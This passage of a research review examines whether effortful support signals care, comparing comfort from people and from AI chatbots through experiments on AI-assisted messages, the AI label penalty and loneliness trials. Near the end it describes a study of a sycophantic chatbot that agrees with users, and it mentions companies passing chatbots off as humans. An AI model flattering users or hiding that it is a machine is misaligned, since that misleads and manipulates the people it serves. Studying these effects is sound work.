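Givers can also misjudge gifts. *Money Can't Buy Love* (Flynn and Adams, 2009) found that people who gave more expensive presents expected more appreciation, but recipients appreciated cheaper presents about as much.

Recipients who notice a sacrifice may not enjoy it. Righetti, Visserman and Impett review research on couples in *Sacrifices* and conclude that sacrifice can harm the giver's well-being and is "a mixed blessing for the recipient". One reason is guilt. In *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*, Gao, Jolly and colleagues (2024) asked 1,619 people in China about times when someone had helped them or offered to. When explaining why they felt indebted, 91.9% named guilt at burdening the helper, and 39.2% named a sense of obligation because the helper seemed to want something. People who expected to feel more guilt were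 more likely to have refused the help.

Gao and colleagues then set up a game with 108 participants, who expected 20 seconds of electric shocks in each round. Participants believed a stranger had decided how much of 20 yuan to spend on shortening the pain, though a computer had set the amounts. They also learned whether the stranger had known that participants could pay some money back. When the stranger had known this, participants thought the help showed less care and the stranger expected more in return. This difference grew as the stranger spent more.

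Greater spending normally also meant less pain, so the game doesn't isolate the effect of cost. But in the comparison between the two kinds of stranger, the same money bought the same relief, and people saw less care when the helper might have been hoping for repayment. The care people see in a sacrifice therefore depends on what else could explain it.

*Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, which repeats and extends a 2006 study, supports the same conclusion. In one of its experiments, with 505 people, participants thought a selfishly motivated helper expected more in return than a kind one (5.89 against 3.65 on a seven-point scale), but they felt more inclined to repay the kind helper (6.44 against 5.76).

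These results suggest how people may judge paid carers, although neither experiment involved any. A patient knows that his nurse earns a wage, which explains most of what she does. He may therefore see more care in the ten minutes she stays after her shift than in the eight hours before it. But because she is paid, he also needn't feel guilty about ringing the bell.

People value the same freedom from debt when they ask AI for help. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30 who had asked AI for advice on how to deal with others. One of them, a car technician, said asking people for help made him feel embarrassed, "like I owe them a favor", and asking AI did not. Another said people became impatient when he repeated himself. The man at 2 a.m. may likewise decide not to wake his friend because he knows how much trouble it would be for her. That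 trouble would have made her reply mean more to him than the chatbot's, but it also stops him from asking.

### When AI takes over the writing

If people read effort as care, a friend who lets AI write her messages should seem to care less. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six preregistered studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues, in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks from computer code to wedding vows. Using AI for love letters, apologies and vows made someone seem less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even if the person was honest about it and gave good reasons. Using it for code or schedules drew far less criticism. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports lower ratings of AI users' moral character across four studies with 1,219 people in three countries, and attributes them to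 perceived effort.

People may object to a friend getting help with a message from anyone, not only from AI. *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023) tested how people respond to such help. According to Wan and Hwang's summary, participants thought that a friend who used AI had made less effort, which could lower their satisfaction with the friendship. But their satisfaction did not differ significantly whether the friend got advice from AI or from another person.

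Love letters, apologies and vows are all warm messages, so a fall in ratings could mean either that people hold AI use against the sender or that they give the sender less credit for the message. Khadpe and colleagues could separate these because John, the imaginary friend in their study, also sent cold messages. The note about AI made him seem less warm when he apologised or thanked people, but not when he boasted or blamed them. If people had held AI use against him, he should have seemed less warm then too. The note did lower ratings of his competence across all the messages, from 4.70 to 4.09 on a seven-point scale. Yet only 11 of the 145 reasons people gave for his using AI were that he was lazy.

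On this account, the only harm AI assistance does is to make a message less informative. That loss may be serious for someone in distress, to whom a message may matter mainly because it shows that another person has paid attention. *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem from the writer's side. The team built PeerPen, a tool for online mental health forums where untrained volunteers answer people in distress. It can draft a reply or suggest changes to one that the volunteer has written. Fifteen people each used it to answer four or five real posts on a mock-up of Reddit, then discussed it in interviews.

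Many participants found replying easier. One, who had been afraid of saying the wrong thing, called the draft a "launch pad" and had more energy to answer other posts. Several of those who became more willing to reply had previously only read such forums, so the effort of writing had kept them from helping. Participants rated their replies at about 4.6 out of 5 for empathy.

Yet some of the same people questioned what the replies would mean. The participant who liked the launch pad worried that easy replies could detach the writer from the other person's feelings, and said they would use the tool to answer a stranger but not someone they knew. Another imagined a suicidal person finding out and thinking, "you can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment". Participants also expected that if such tools became common, people would start to doubt replies written without AI, which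 Kim and colleagues call "authorship spillover". Experiments by Matan Rubin and colleagues suggest that this worry is realistic. AI wrote all of the replies in those experiments, but recipients felt less empathy in replies labelled as human when they suspected that AI had helped.

Kim and colleagues conclude that designers should distinguish between two kinds of effort. Struggling to find the right words doesn't help the person in distress and can stop a volunteer from replying at all, but thinking about what that person is going through is part of the attention they hoped for. The order of work also affected how participants felt about their replies. One who wrote first and then asked for suggestions felt that the reply was about half their own, while others who began with an AI draft felt that they were cleaning up the AI's work.

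Nobody in distress received these replies, so the study's evidence about recipients consists of predictions by 15 volunteers. Their predictions agree with the experiments on AI-assisted messages, but those experiments also asked people to imagine the situation. A person who posts at night and gets no answer might prefer an AI-assisted reply to silence, but none of these studies compared the two.

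### When using AI looks like effort

Most of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed took the opposite view and saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One woman said that if a man asked AI how to talk to her, it would show that he was working hard to understand her and wanted the relationship to continue. Kelly, 26, found out that her mother had been asking AI for advice on talking to her. She said this "felt really warm" and nearly brought her to tears because her mother was trying so hard to be closer to her.

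The findings from the interviews and the experiments can both be right because they mostly concern different uses of AI. John used it to write the message. The people in the interviews mainly used it to work out what had gone wrong and what to do next, and they disliked its wording in close relationships because it sounded like a machine. One of them had lost all her money to a scam and felt that her parents blamed her. AI suggested that they were probably worried, and she later told them how she had felt, which eased the tension. Using AI this way may add to people's thinking about each other instead of replacing it.

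Another possible reason, drawn from the signalling models, is that an act is evidence of care only if someone who didn't care would have acted differently. A man who doesn't care about his friend can still have AI write an apology in a few seconds. Readers of John's message presumably compared him with a John who had written it himself, and thought less of him. A mother who doesn't care about her daughter has little reason to ask anyone how to talk to her, and Kelly was probably comparing her mother with one who had gone on talking to her as before.

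Kelly also had a lifetime of other evidence about her mother, whereas John's readers knew almost nothing about him. And all 26 people had used AI for this purpose, so they knew how much work it could involve and had a motive to think well of it. Most were young and Chinese, and older people or those who avoid AI might be less forgiving. Even within this group, a few disagreed. One woman said that a person who used AI would be "taking a shortcut" in getting to know her, and another called it perfunctory.

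A better test would vary the use of AI within the same friendship. Some recipients would learn that a friend had used AI to write them a consoling message. Others would learn that the friend had used it to understand their situation and then written the message in her own words. A third group would hear nothing from the friend. If the signalling explanation is right, the friend who used AI to understand the situation should seem nearly as caring as one who had no help, and perhaps more caring if the situation was hard to understand. In the 2 a.m. case, the friend would ask AI what the father's operation involves and then write her own message to the man.

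## Experiments comparing support from people and from AI

In the experiments on apologies and AI-assisted messages, the sender was always a person. When a chatbot replies by itself, its words differ from a person's, and the recipient also knows that a machine wrote them. Researchers have used three designs to separate the effect of the words from the effect of that knowledge.

In a blind rating, judges compare replies without knowing who wrote them. This could show whether the chatbot sent the man at 2 a.m. a better message than his friend would have. In a labelling experiment, everyone gets a reply from the same source, but the researchers tell some people that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. This could show how much the man's comfort depended on who he thought had sent the message. In a choice experiment, people decide whether they want to hear from a person or an AI before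 they read anything. This could show whether he would rather write to his friend or the chatbot.

The results seem to conflict. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Desmond Ong, Amit Goldenberg, Michael Inzlicht and Anat Perry, describes "two dueling effects and a paradox". People rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, but they rate a text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it, and they still tend to prefer hearing from a person. Inzlicht and Perry don't disagree about these findings, though they have argued for opposite views of what AI empathy is worth.

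### Rating replies without knowing who wrote them

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an early study by Ayers and colleagues (2023), who took medical questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer and gave the same questions to ChatGPT. Health professionals who didn't know who had written each answer preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 cases and also judged its answers more empathetic. But ChatGPT's answers were significantly longer. Doctors who answer strangers online have other patients to see, so the study partly measured who had time to write. That matters to patients, since lack of time is one reason human care is scarce, but the study is weak evidence of what doctors could write with more time.

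*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used a stronger human comparison. In four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one human reply and one from GPT-4. The first two experiments used replies from the five most compassionate of ten writers, and the other two used replies from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them in all four experiments, even when they knew which was which. In the last experiment, readers rated the AI's replies higher partly because they seemed more responsive, for example by paraphrasing what the person had said, validating their feelings and offering support.

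The crisis volunteers had trained to help people by telephone, where they can hear the caller's voice and ask questions. In this study they wrote a single reply and could not ask anything. The readers were also bystanders, who could judge whether a reply was well put but needed nothing from the person who wrote it.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in an experiment both papers discuss, asked the recipients themselves how heard they felt. Participants described a complicated situation they were dealing with and got a reply written for them by either a person or an AI. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but any reply made them feel less heard if they believed it came from an AI. The AI label roughly offset the benefit of the AI's better wording, so when the labels were truthful, people felt about equally heard by both, according to Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

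### The AI penalty for identical words

People rate a supportive message lower when they believe it comes from an AI, an effect that Ong and his co-authors call the AI penalty. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on it, nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply they believed was from either an AI or another person, though an AI wrote every reply. People who thought a person had written to them found the reply more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative emotions.

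In the first study, participants waited 60 seconds for a reply that combined understanding, shared feeling and concern. The penalty for believing the reply came from an AI was 0.34 standard deviations, well under half the effect that a costly apology had on sincerity ratings in Ohtsubo and Watanabe's experiments. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated this study with 272 people and a newer model, and found a penalty of 0.47. Both groups in the replication gave the replies average empathy ratings above 8 out of 10, so people who thought an AI had replied were still fairly satisfied. Their ratings of mutual warmth, trust and feeling uplifted averaged 69.7 out of 100, compared with 77.6 among those who thought a person had replied.

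The penalty persisted when Rubin and colleagues varied the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the language model that wrote them. The delay matters because an instant reply looks effortless. Replies presented as human took just as long to arrive as those presented as AI, so speed can't explain the penalty. A company is therefore unlikely to remove the penalty by making its chatbot wait before replying.

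The kind of support a reply offered made more difference. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that each focused on understanding the participant, sharing their feelings or caring about them, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* People rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI, but rated the other two kinds lower when they were labeled as AI. Zhao found a similar pattern when participants rated these aspects of a single reply separately.

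This pattern can be explained without assuming that people care what the writer gives up to reply. A description of the man's guilt about the ambulance is equally accurate whoever writes it, but "my heart aches for you" is true only if the writer feels something, so people may rate the AI's version lower because they think it is false. A label also changes other beliefs, such as whether another human being now knows what happened to you. Labelling experiments therefore show that the source matters, but they can't show that it matters because of what the writer gives up.

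### When people suspect that AI helped

In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, people who suspected AI help in a supposedly human reply found it less supportive and less empathic. But the researchers hadn't suggested AI help to anyone, so people may have suspected it because they already found the reply stilted or generic. Khadpe and colleagues, by contrast, decided who saw the note on John's apology.

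Zhao looked for the same effect in a much smaller sample than Rubin's and found a difference in the expected direction, but it could have been due to chance. Zhao wonders whether people have become more tolerant of AI help as it has become common, as long as they believe the message comes from a person. Perry expects familiarity to have the opposite effect, and warns in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (Steigman, 2025) that messages may stop seeming sincere at all as people come to assume that every message is AI-generated. Both could happen if people stopped blaming senders for using AI and also stopped learning much from what they sent.

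### Waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues also let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Accounts differ on how long people were willing to wait. Steigman says they would wait days or even weeks. The science magazine Nautilus, reporting on a talk by Perry, says that 40% were willing to wait up to two years, while 60% preferred to hear from the chatbot right away. The experimenters almost certainly did not make anyone wait two years, so these answers are better evidence of how people feel about AI than of what they would do when they needed support.

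People who chose to wait expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some participants chose to wait even when the person would only read what they had written and would not reply.

These last participants would get no words at all, so they can't have wanted better wording. They may have wanted some of a person's limited attention, in which case its scarcity could have been part of the appeal. Or they may just have wanted another person to know what had happened to them, which a reader with unlimited time could have given them equally well.

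### Choosing a person but rating the AI higher

In Rubin's experiments, an AI wrote the replies that were said to come from a person. Wenger and colleagues instead told people truthfully who would reply and let them choose. In the first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations. In one, you arrive at your parents' house to finally tell your father how much you care about him, and find an ambulance outside because he has died in his sleep. After each situation, participants chose between a deck marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI" and read a reply from it. Research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o had written the AI replies.

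The second study repeated this with undergraduates. The third used better human replies, taken from Ovsyannikova's selected writers and crisis volunteers, and included happy events. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and said for each whether they wanted a person or an AI to respond. They knew they would get real replies to two. The researchers then recruited a different person online to write each human reply, and participants later returned to read and rate the replies they received.

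The table shows how often people chose a human and how far the AI's replies led in the ratings. Participants rated the replies on a seven-point scale and the effort behind them on a five-point scale. The column "AI's lead in quality or feeling heard" gives the lead in overall quality for Study 1 and in feeling heard for Studies 2 to 4.

| Study | Human writers | Participants | Chose a human | AI's lead in quality or feeling heard | AI's lead in perceived effort |
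|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research assistants | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Research assistants | 196 | 57.8% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Selected writers and crisis volunteers | 195 | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 4 | People recruited online | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

In every study, people chose humans more often than chance, although the AI's replies scored higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference was modest and varied between people. In the fourth study, 48% chose a human for most of their situations, 26% chose the AI for most, and 26% split their choices evenly.

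The paradox is less strange given that participants chose before they read the replies. They may have wrongly expected the human replies to be better, in which case experience might change their minds. They may also have wanted something that the main ratings didn't measure. When Wenger and colleagues asked how connected people felt to the responder and how authentic the reply seemed, the AI did not reliably beat the better human writers. People are also reluctant to take AI's advice on dating and moral dilemmas, so their choices may reflect a general distrust of AI rather than anything specific to comfort.

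The ratings may also be biased because participants rated only the replies they had chosen. Someone who thought AI was good with work problems but bad with grief, for example, could have chosen it only for work problems. In the fourth study, people who always chose the same source rated only that source, so the comparison left out those with the firmest preferences.

### Perceived effort and the simple explanation

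Wenger and colleagues found evidence that people value effort, but in all four studies, people thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies. These results don't support a simple explanation for the AI penalty, which is that people see effort as a sign of care and discount what a chatbot writes because they know it makes no effort.

Wenger and colleagues aren't sure what people meant by this. Participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, judging how hard a human would have had to work to write the same thing. Or they may have seen effort in the text without considering that the AI had made none. They may also have been using "effort" to mean length and polish. Juan, Wang and Lee deliberately substitute qualities of the text for effort in the same way when they propose treating emotional richness and tailoring as signs of cost.

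The studies also measured how closely perceived effort was associated with felt empathy. In Study 2, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more point of empathy when a person had written the reply, but only 0.59 when the AI had. For feeling heard, the figures were 1.09 and 0.72. The difference for empathy was smaller in Study 3 (0.78 and 0.62). It was large again in Study 4 (0.95 and 0.49), but that study had far fewer replies to compare, so the difference could have been due to chance.

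People may give AI less credit for the effort they see, but they don't seem to rate it lower for making too little effort. That would make sense if the 0.59 mostly reflected the appeal of careful writing, which is much the same whoever wrote it, and the extra 0.41 reflected what a person's work shows about them. C. Daryl Cameron, a Penn State psychologist who co-wrote the study, also describes this result in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), saying that human writers catch up with the AI as people see more effort in the replies.

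These studies don't show that effort caused the higher ratings. In Studies 2 to 4, participants rated a reply and the effort behind it together, so those who liked a reply may have rated both generously. People may also be more willing to praise a stranger than a program for good work, which could make the link between perceived effort and ratings steeper for human writers even if participants learned nothing about how much the writer cared.

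### Empathy as a prediction about the future

In 2023, Perry argued that effort is one of the things that make human empathy valuable, because spending emotional energy on someone shows that they matter to you. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry argues more specifically that someone's empathy leads us to revise our expectations about how close we will become and how committed they will be to us. In Perry's account, empathy does this less well when it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced to an AI. Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy builds a relationship so that he can turn to the other person when he needs help later.

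Perry's proposal resembles the trust game, in which staying up tonight is evidence of how someone will act on Friday. It could also explain why a chatbot's apparent effort counts for less. Even if the man thinks a long, careful reply took a lot of work, it gives him no reason to change what he expects from the chatbot on Friday. The chatbot answers everyone, so it will answer him then regardless of what it wrote tonight, which is the pooling described in the signalling models.

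The proposal fits these experiments less well. A human reply might come from a research assistant who had written it months earlier, and participants had no reason to expect to hear from the writer again. Participants still preferred a person, even though there was no future closeness to predict. Perry could answer that we learn to respond to empathy among people we will meet again, and then respond the same way to strangers. This is plausible, but it would mean that participants were following a habit that gave them no useful information about the person who had replied.

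Most of the evidence on effort comes from asking people how much effort they perceive. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller or the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people reported. These experiments come closer to testing the effect of effort directly than anything in Wenger's studies, but Perry's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. It also describes perceived effort, which may differ from the effort the experimenters arranged.

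Even if experiments clearly showed that people value support more when it takes effort, the reason could still be unclear. People might value effort because it predicts how the supporter will treat them later, or they might value it for its own sake, as the constitutive claim would suggest. One way to test this is to compare support from a new colleague with support from a stranger on a train whom they will never meet again. The stranger's effort should count for much less than the colleague's if people value effort as a prediction, but about equally if they value it for its own sake.

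### Whether the contests test only "thin" empathy

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, argued in 2024 that AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's lives. They focus on how these expressions affect the people who read them, leaving aside whether an AI can have empathy. People often tell a virtual agent more than they would tell a person because they worry less about being judged, and they feel as good afterwards as when they confide in a person. Inzlicht and colleagues also tested ChatGPT with prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments. It did not become reluctant to express empathy over time, as people do, or express more empathy for some groups than others. It also refused to make unfair exceptions for someone it had just sympathised with.

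These were informal tests of one chatbot, and Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge the dangers. They share Earp and colleagues' worry that tireless empathy may make human carers seem disappointing. People may also leave consoling others to AI and lose the skill, as drivers who always use GPS may lose their sense of direction. An AI that sympathises with everyone may encourage someone who is treating other people badly. Inzlicht and colleagues also accept that impartiality, which they count in AI's favour, could be a weakness, since people may feel most cared for when someone makes an effort for them in particular.

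Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton University, objects to the contests behind such claims. Crockett argues that they make humans behave like machines, so they don't show that machines can do what humans do. A person who has to console a stranger in one written paragraph can't use most of what makes people good at comforting each other. The Association for Psychological Science credits Crockett with a distinction between "thin" and "thick" empathy. Roughly, thin empathy is what a message can convey, while thick empathy needs someone who is present, knows you and can help. The man's friend shows thin empathy when she writes at 2 a.m. and thick empathy when she drives him to the hospital.

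The objection applies to every experiment described so far, because the doctors, the crisis volunteers and the people recruited online all wrote short texts to strangers. Crockett also worries about the consequences of treating such texts as the standard. *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) reports on a symposium where Crockett asked how we came to expect so much from machines and so little from ourselves and each other. Crockett goes further in *What AI Can’t Know*, drawing on Buddhist ethics to argue that nobody can program compassion, because ethical wisdom is embodied and people develop it through their relationships.

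Defenders of empathic AI reply that the recipient should help decide what counts as empathy. Cameron tells Penn State that the debate has paid too much attention to what AI is not, such as embodied or real, and that researchers should believe people who say its empathy has value for them. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* also proposes an alternative to defining empathy by the empathizer's own emotional experience. Joshua Wenger adds that AI may be most valuable when no person is available. Wenger's experiments did not test that case, because participants could always choose a human.

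This is a good defence of using AI for comfort, but it doesn't answer Crockett's criticism of the contests. Thin empathy can be worth having, and someone who feels better after reading a chatbot's message isn't mistaken about feeling better. But he can't tell from the message whether a chatbot is better at empathy than his friend, because the comparison left out most of what his friend could do for him. Cameron largely agrees, saying he might accept less skilful empathy from someone he knows well, such as a best friend.

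### Averaged human writing and the comparison with placebos

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Mark Thornton describes a chatbot's comfort as an average of many people's replies, which he considers a more mundane and less dehumanizing way to understand the results of these experiments. On this view, it is less impressive when a chatbot outperforms a volunteer, because one person is being compared with the combined replies of many. The result therefore doesn't show that people are bad at empathy.

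If Thornton is right, AI should have a larger lead over ordinary writers than over good ones. Wenger's results are consistent with this. The AI's lead in making people feel heard was 0.84 points over research assistants and only 0.21 over the selected writers and crisis volunteers. But Study 3 also used different situations, half of them happy, so the better writers may not fully explain the smaller lead. Averaging is also an incomplete explanation, because developers then train models towards the answers that raters prefer, which could make a model better than the average of what it has read.

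Thornton also compares empathic AI with a placebo, a treatment that helps people although it has no active ingredient. The comparison is meant to separate whether AI empathy works from whether people should use it. Thornton suggests that even clear benefits might not justify adopting it, much as a doctor may be wrong to give a patient sugar pills even if the patient improves.

The usual objection to placebos is that the doctor has to deceive the patient. That objection applies to a company that passes its chatbot off as a person, which Inzlicht and colleagues also condemn as dishonest and manipulative. It applies much less to the man at 2 a.m., who knows he is writing to a chatbot. Wenger's participants also knew, and still felt more heard by the AI. But even a patient who knows they are taking a placebo may feel better and put off finding a treatment for the underlying illness. Comfort from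 a chatbot has the same drawback if it makes a lonely person feel well enough to stop calling friends.

### Beyond a single written reply

Most of these experiments used text, which may make both people and AI seem more empathic than they would in speech. *The empathic voice penalty* reports that people perceive less empathy in a message when they hear it than when they read it, whether it comes from a human or an AI. Chatbots that speak may therefore lose some of the advantage they have in writing. Crisis volunteers might also seem less empathic on the telephone, but they could at least respond to what the caller said next.

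The models in these studies are old. Ovsyannikova's experiments used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and Wenger's used GPT-4o. Newer models may well write better replies, which would increase the AI's lead in blind ratings. There is less reason to expect the AI penalty to shrink, because labelling experiments compare identical texts and better writing raises ratings under both labels. The penalty was no smaller with Zhao's newer model than with the first model Rubin used.

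A more serious limitation for the question about cost is that the human writers in these experiments were strangers to the people they wrote to. When a friend loses sleep to support someone, it means something partly because of their history together. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that some people now have a history with an AI companion, which could change how they hear its replies. The researchers also asked mainly for positive judgments, so someone who found a chatbot's sympathy both comforting and slightly disturbing had no way to report the second reaction.

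Finally, a rating taken just after reading measures how a reply feels at that moment. It can't show whether the man slept, whether he called his sister the next day, or whether he would still find the chatbot comforting after a month of bad nights. A higher-rated reply could leave him no better off a few days later, and he could remember a lower-rated one instead.

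## Trials and follow-up studies of people who use AI for company

A chatbot can comfort someone in the moment and still leave them just as lonely a month later. To study the effects of regular use, researchers have run trials lasting from five days to six weeks and have surveyed users over about a year. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so a clear difference between the groups at the end is probably due to what each group did. In a follow-up study, people choose how much to use a chatbot, and the reasons for that choice may also explain how they feel later.

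### A chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues (2026) gave 296 first-semester university students one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-semester student, picked at random. Others texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence about their day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. Loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and by about 2% in each of the others, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

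Sam did well by the standards of experiments that rate single messages. Its messages expressed more empathy than the students' did, and people were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary. But two weeks of talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing a sentence a day in the diary. Students talking to Sam and students with a human partner both exchanged eight to ten messages a day, so more chatting doesn't explain the results of the students with a human partner.

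Costly signaling does not obviously explain the human partner's advantage. The researchers told the pairs to send at least one meaningful message a day, so even a student who didn't care about her partner would have texted. Only effort beyond that, such as writing at length the night before an exam, could be good evidence that she cared.

Unlike Sam, the human partner also had a life of her own to talk about, so the two students could take turns confiding. She was new at university too and sometimes needed support herself. Students expressed far less empathy to Sam than to a human partner, and Li thinks this matters because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back." A fellow student could also become a friend or invite her partner to a study group. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that a third of the students with human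 partners exchanged contact details at the end, and that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting.

The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered, because the human partners differed from Sam in all of them at once. Researchers could separate them by telling some partners only to listen, or by pairing students at distant universities who would never meet. If students still felt less lonely with a partner who only listened, the chance to give support would not be necessary for the benefit. If the benefit disappeared when the partners could never meet, the prospect of friendship would be a better explanation.

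Sam may also have been a poor example of a companion. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. Li's thesis on the same experiment, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), concludes that texting a peer "may be more effective", which is more cautious than the headlines were.

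### Trials lasting three or four weeks

Longer trials have not found that AI company makes people less lonely either. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 adults, of whom 155 finished. For at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, some talked to the companion app Replika and the others played word games such as Wordle. Both tasks involved typing alone on a screen, which makes the games a better comparison than doing nothing. At the end, the groups did not differ clearly in loneliness or social health, a measure that covers belonging and satisfaction with social activities. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

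After one week, the Replika users reported wanting company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game players did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). Talking to Replika may have made them want company without satisfying the wish, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference, still present after two weeks, was gone by the third and final week.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores were no better. Some people even attributed a mind to the word games, and those who did so more also tended to say the games had affected their relationships more. Part of the link between seeing Replika as humanlike and reporting benefits may therefore come from people who give high ratings to everything.

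For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were about personal matters. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but spent less time socialising. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused these changes.

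In that version of the paper, people who spoke to ChatGPT did somewhat better than those who typed, at least if they didn't use it for long. Another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But the study didn't randomly assign how long people talked, which ranged from an average of one minute a day to almost 28. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

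Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to comparing regular use with almost none. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a model every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to talk to one only once. They also adjusted the models' internal activity so that some behaved as if they wanted a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user, while others avoided this behavior. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

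In the first conversation of the month, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. People also felt less understood over the month, but they became sadder about saying goodbye to every kind of model, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. Their results also count against training chatbots on raters' immediate preferences, because people's first ratings overstated how engaging they would find a relationship-seeking model after a month.

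People in Kirk's trial liked a model equally whether or not it had access to earlier chats. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used summaries of earlier conversations, some used answers to a long survey, and others had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept talking to it, whatever information it had. Five days is a short time to build a shared history, but neither trial suggests that having access to facts about someone is enough to make a chatbot's company much more valuable to them.

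### Trials that found a benefit

Some experiments have found that AI company relieves loneliness, at least for a while. In one that De Freitas ran with colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. People who used the companion daily for a week felt this relief each time, but it did not build up from day to day. That is compatible with Li's trial, in which Sam improved students' moods without making them less lonely two weeks later.

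A longer trial did find lasting gains. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions either to a waiting list or to use Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot called Sunnie. After six weeks, positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations higher among the app users. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among the app users, who also gained a stronger sense of belonging. The app did not clearly reduce negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

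Students on the waiting list knew they didn't have the app, and those who used it may have reported feeling better partly because they expected to. Two of the researchers work for Flourish Science, which makes the app, and another, De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it. The result is also weak evidence for constant AI company, because students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week and Sunnie encouraged them to do things with other people, such as paying someone a compliment. Cachia and colleagues suspect that this contact helped reduce loneliness. Flourish Science plans to enrol 2,500 people in its next trial, the *Study of Student Flourishing*, and compare using the app alone with using it alongside a human buddy.

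AI can also help people approach each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues with people who needed to have a difficult conversation. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The man's chatbot could similarly help him work out how to tell his sister that he is frightened.

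### Whether an agreeable chatbot changes what people expect of each other

Earp et al. and Inzlicht et al. worry that people who get used to tireless support will find human carers disappointing. The closest test of this so far is *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 people. The researchers gave the same model different instructions, so that the sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides.

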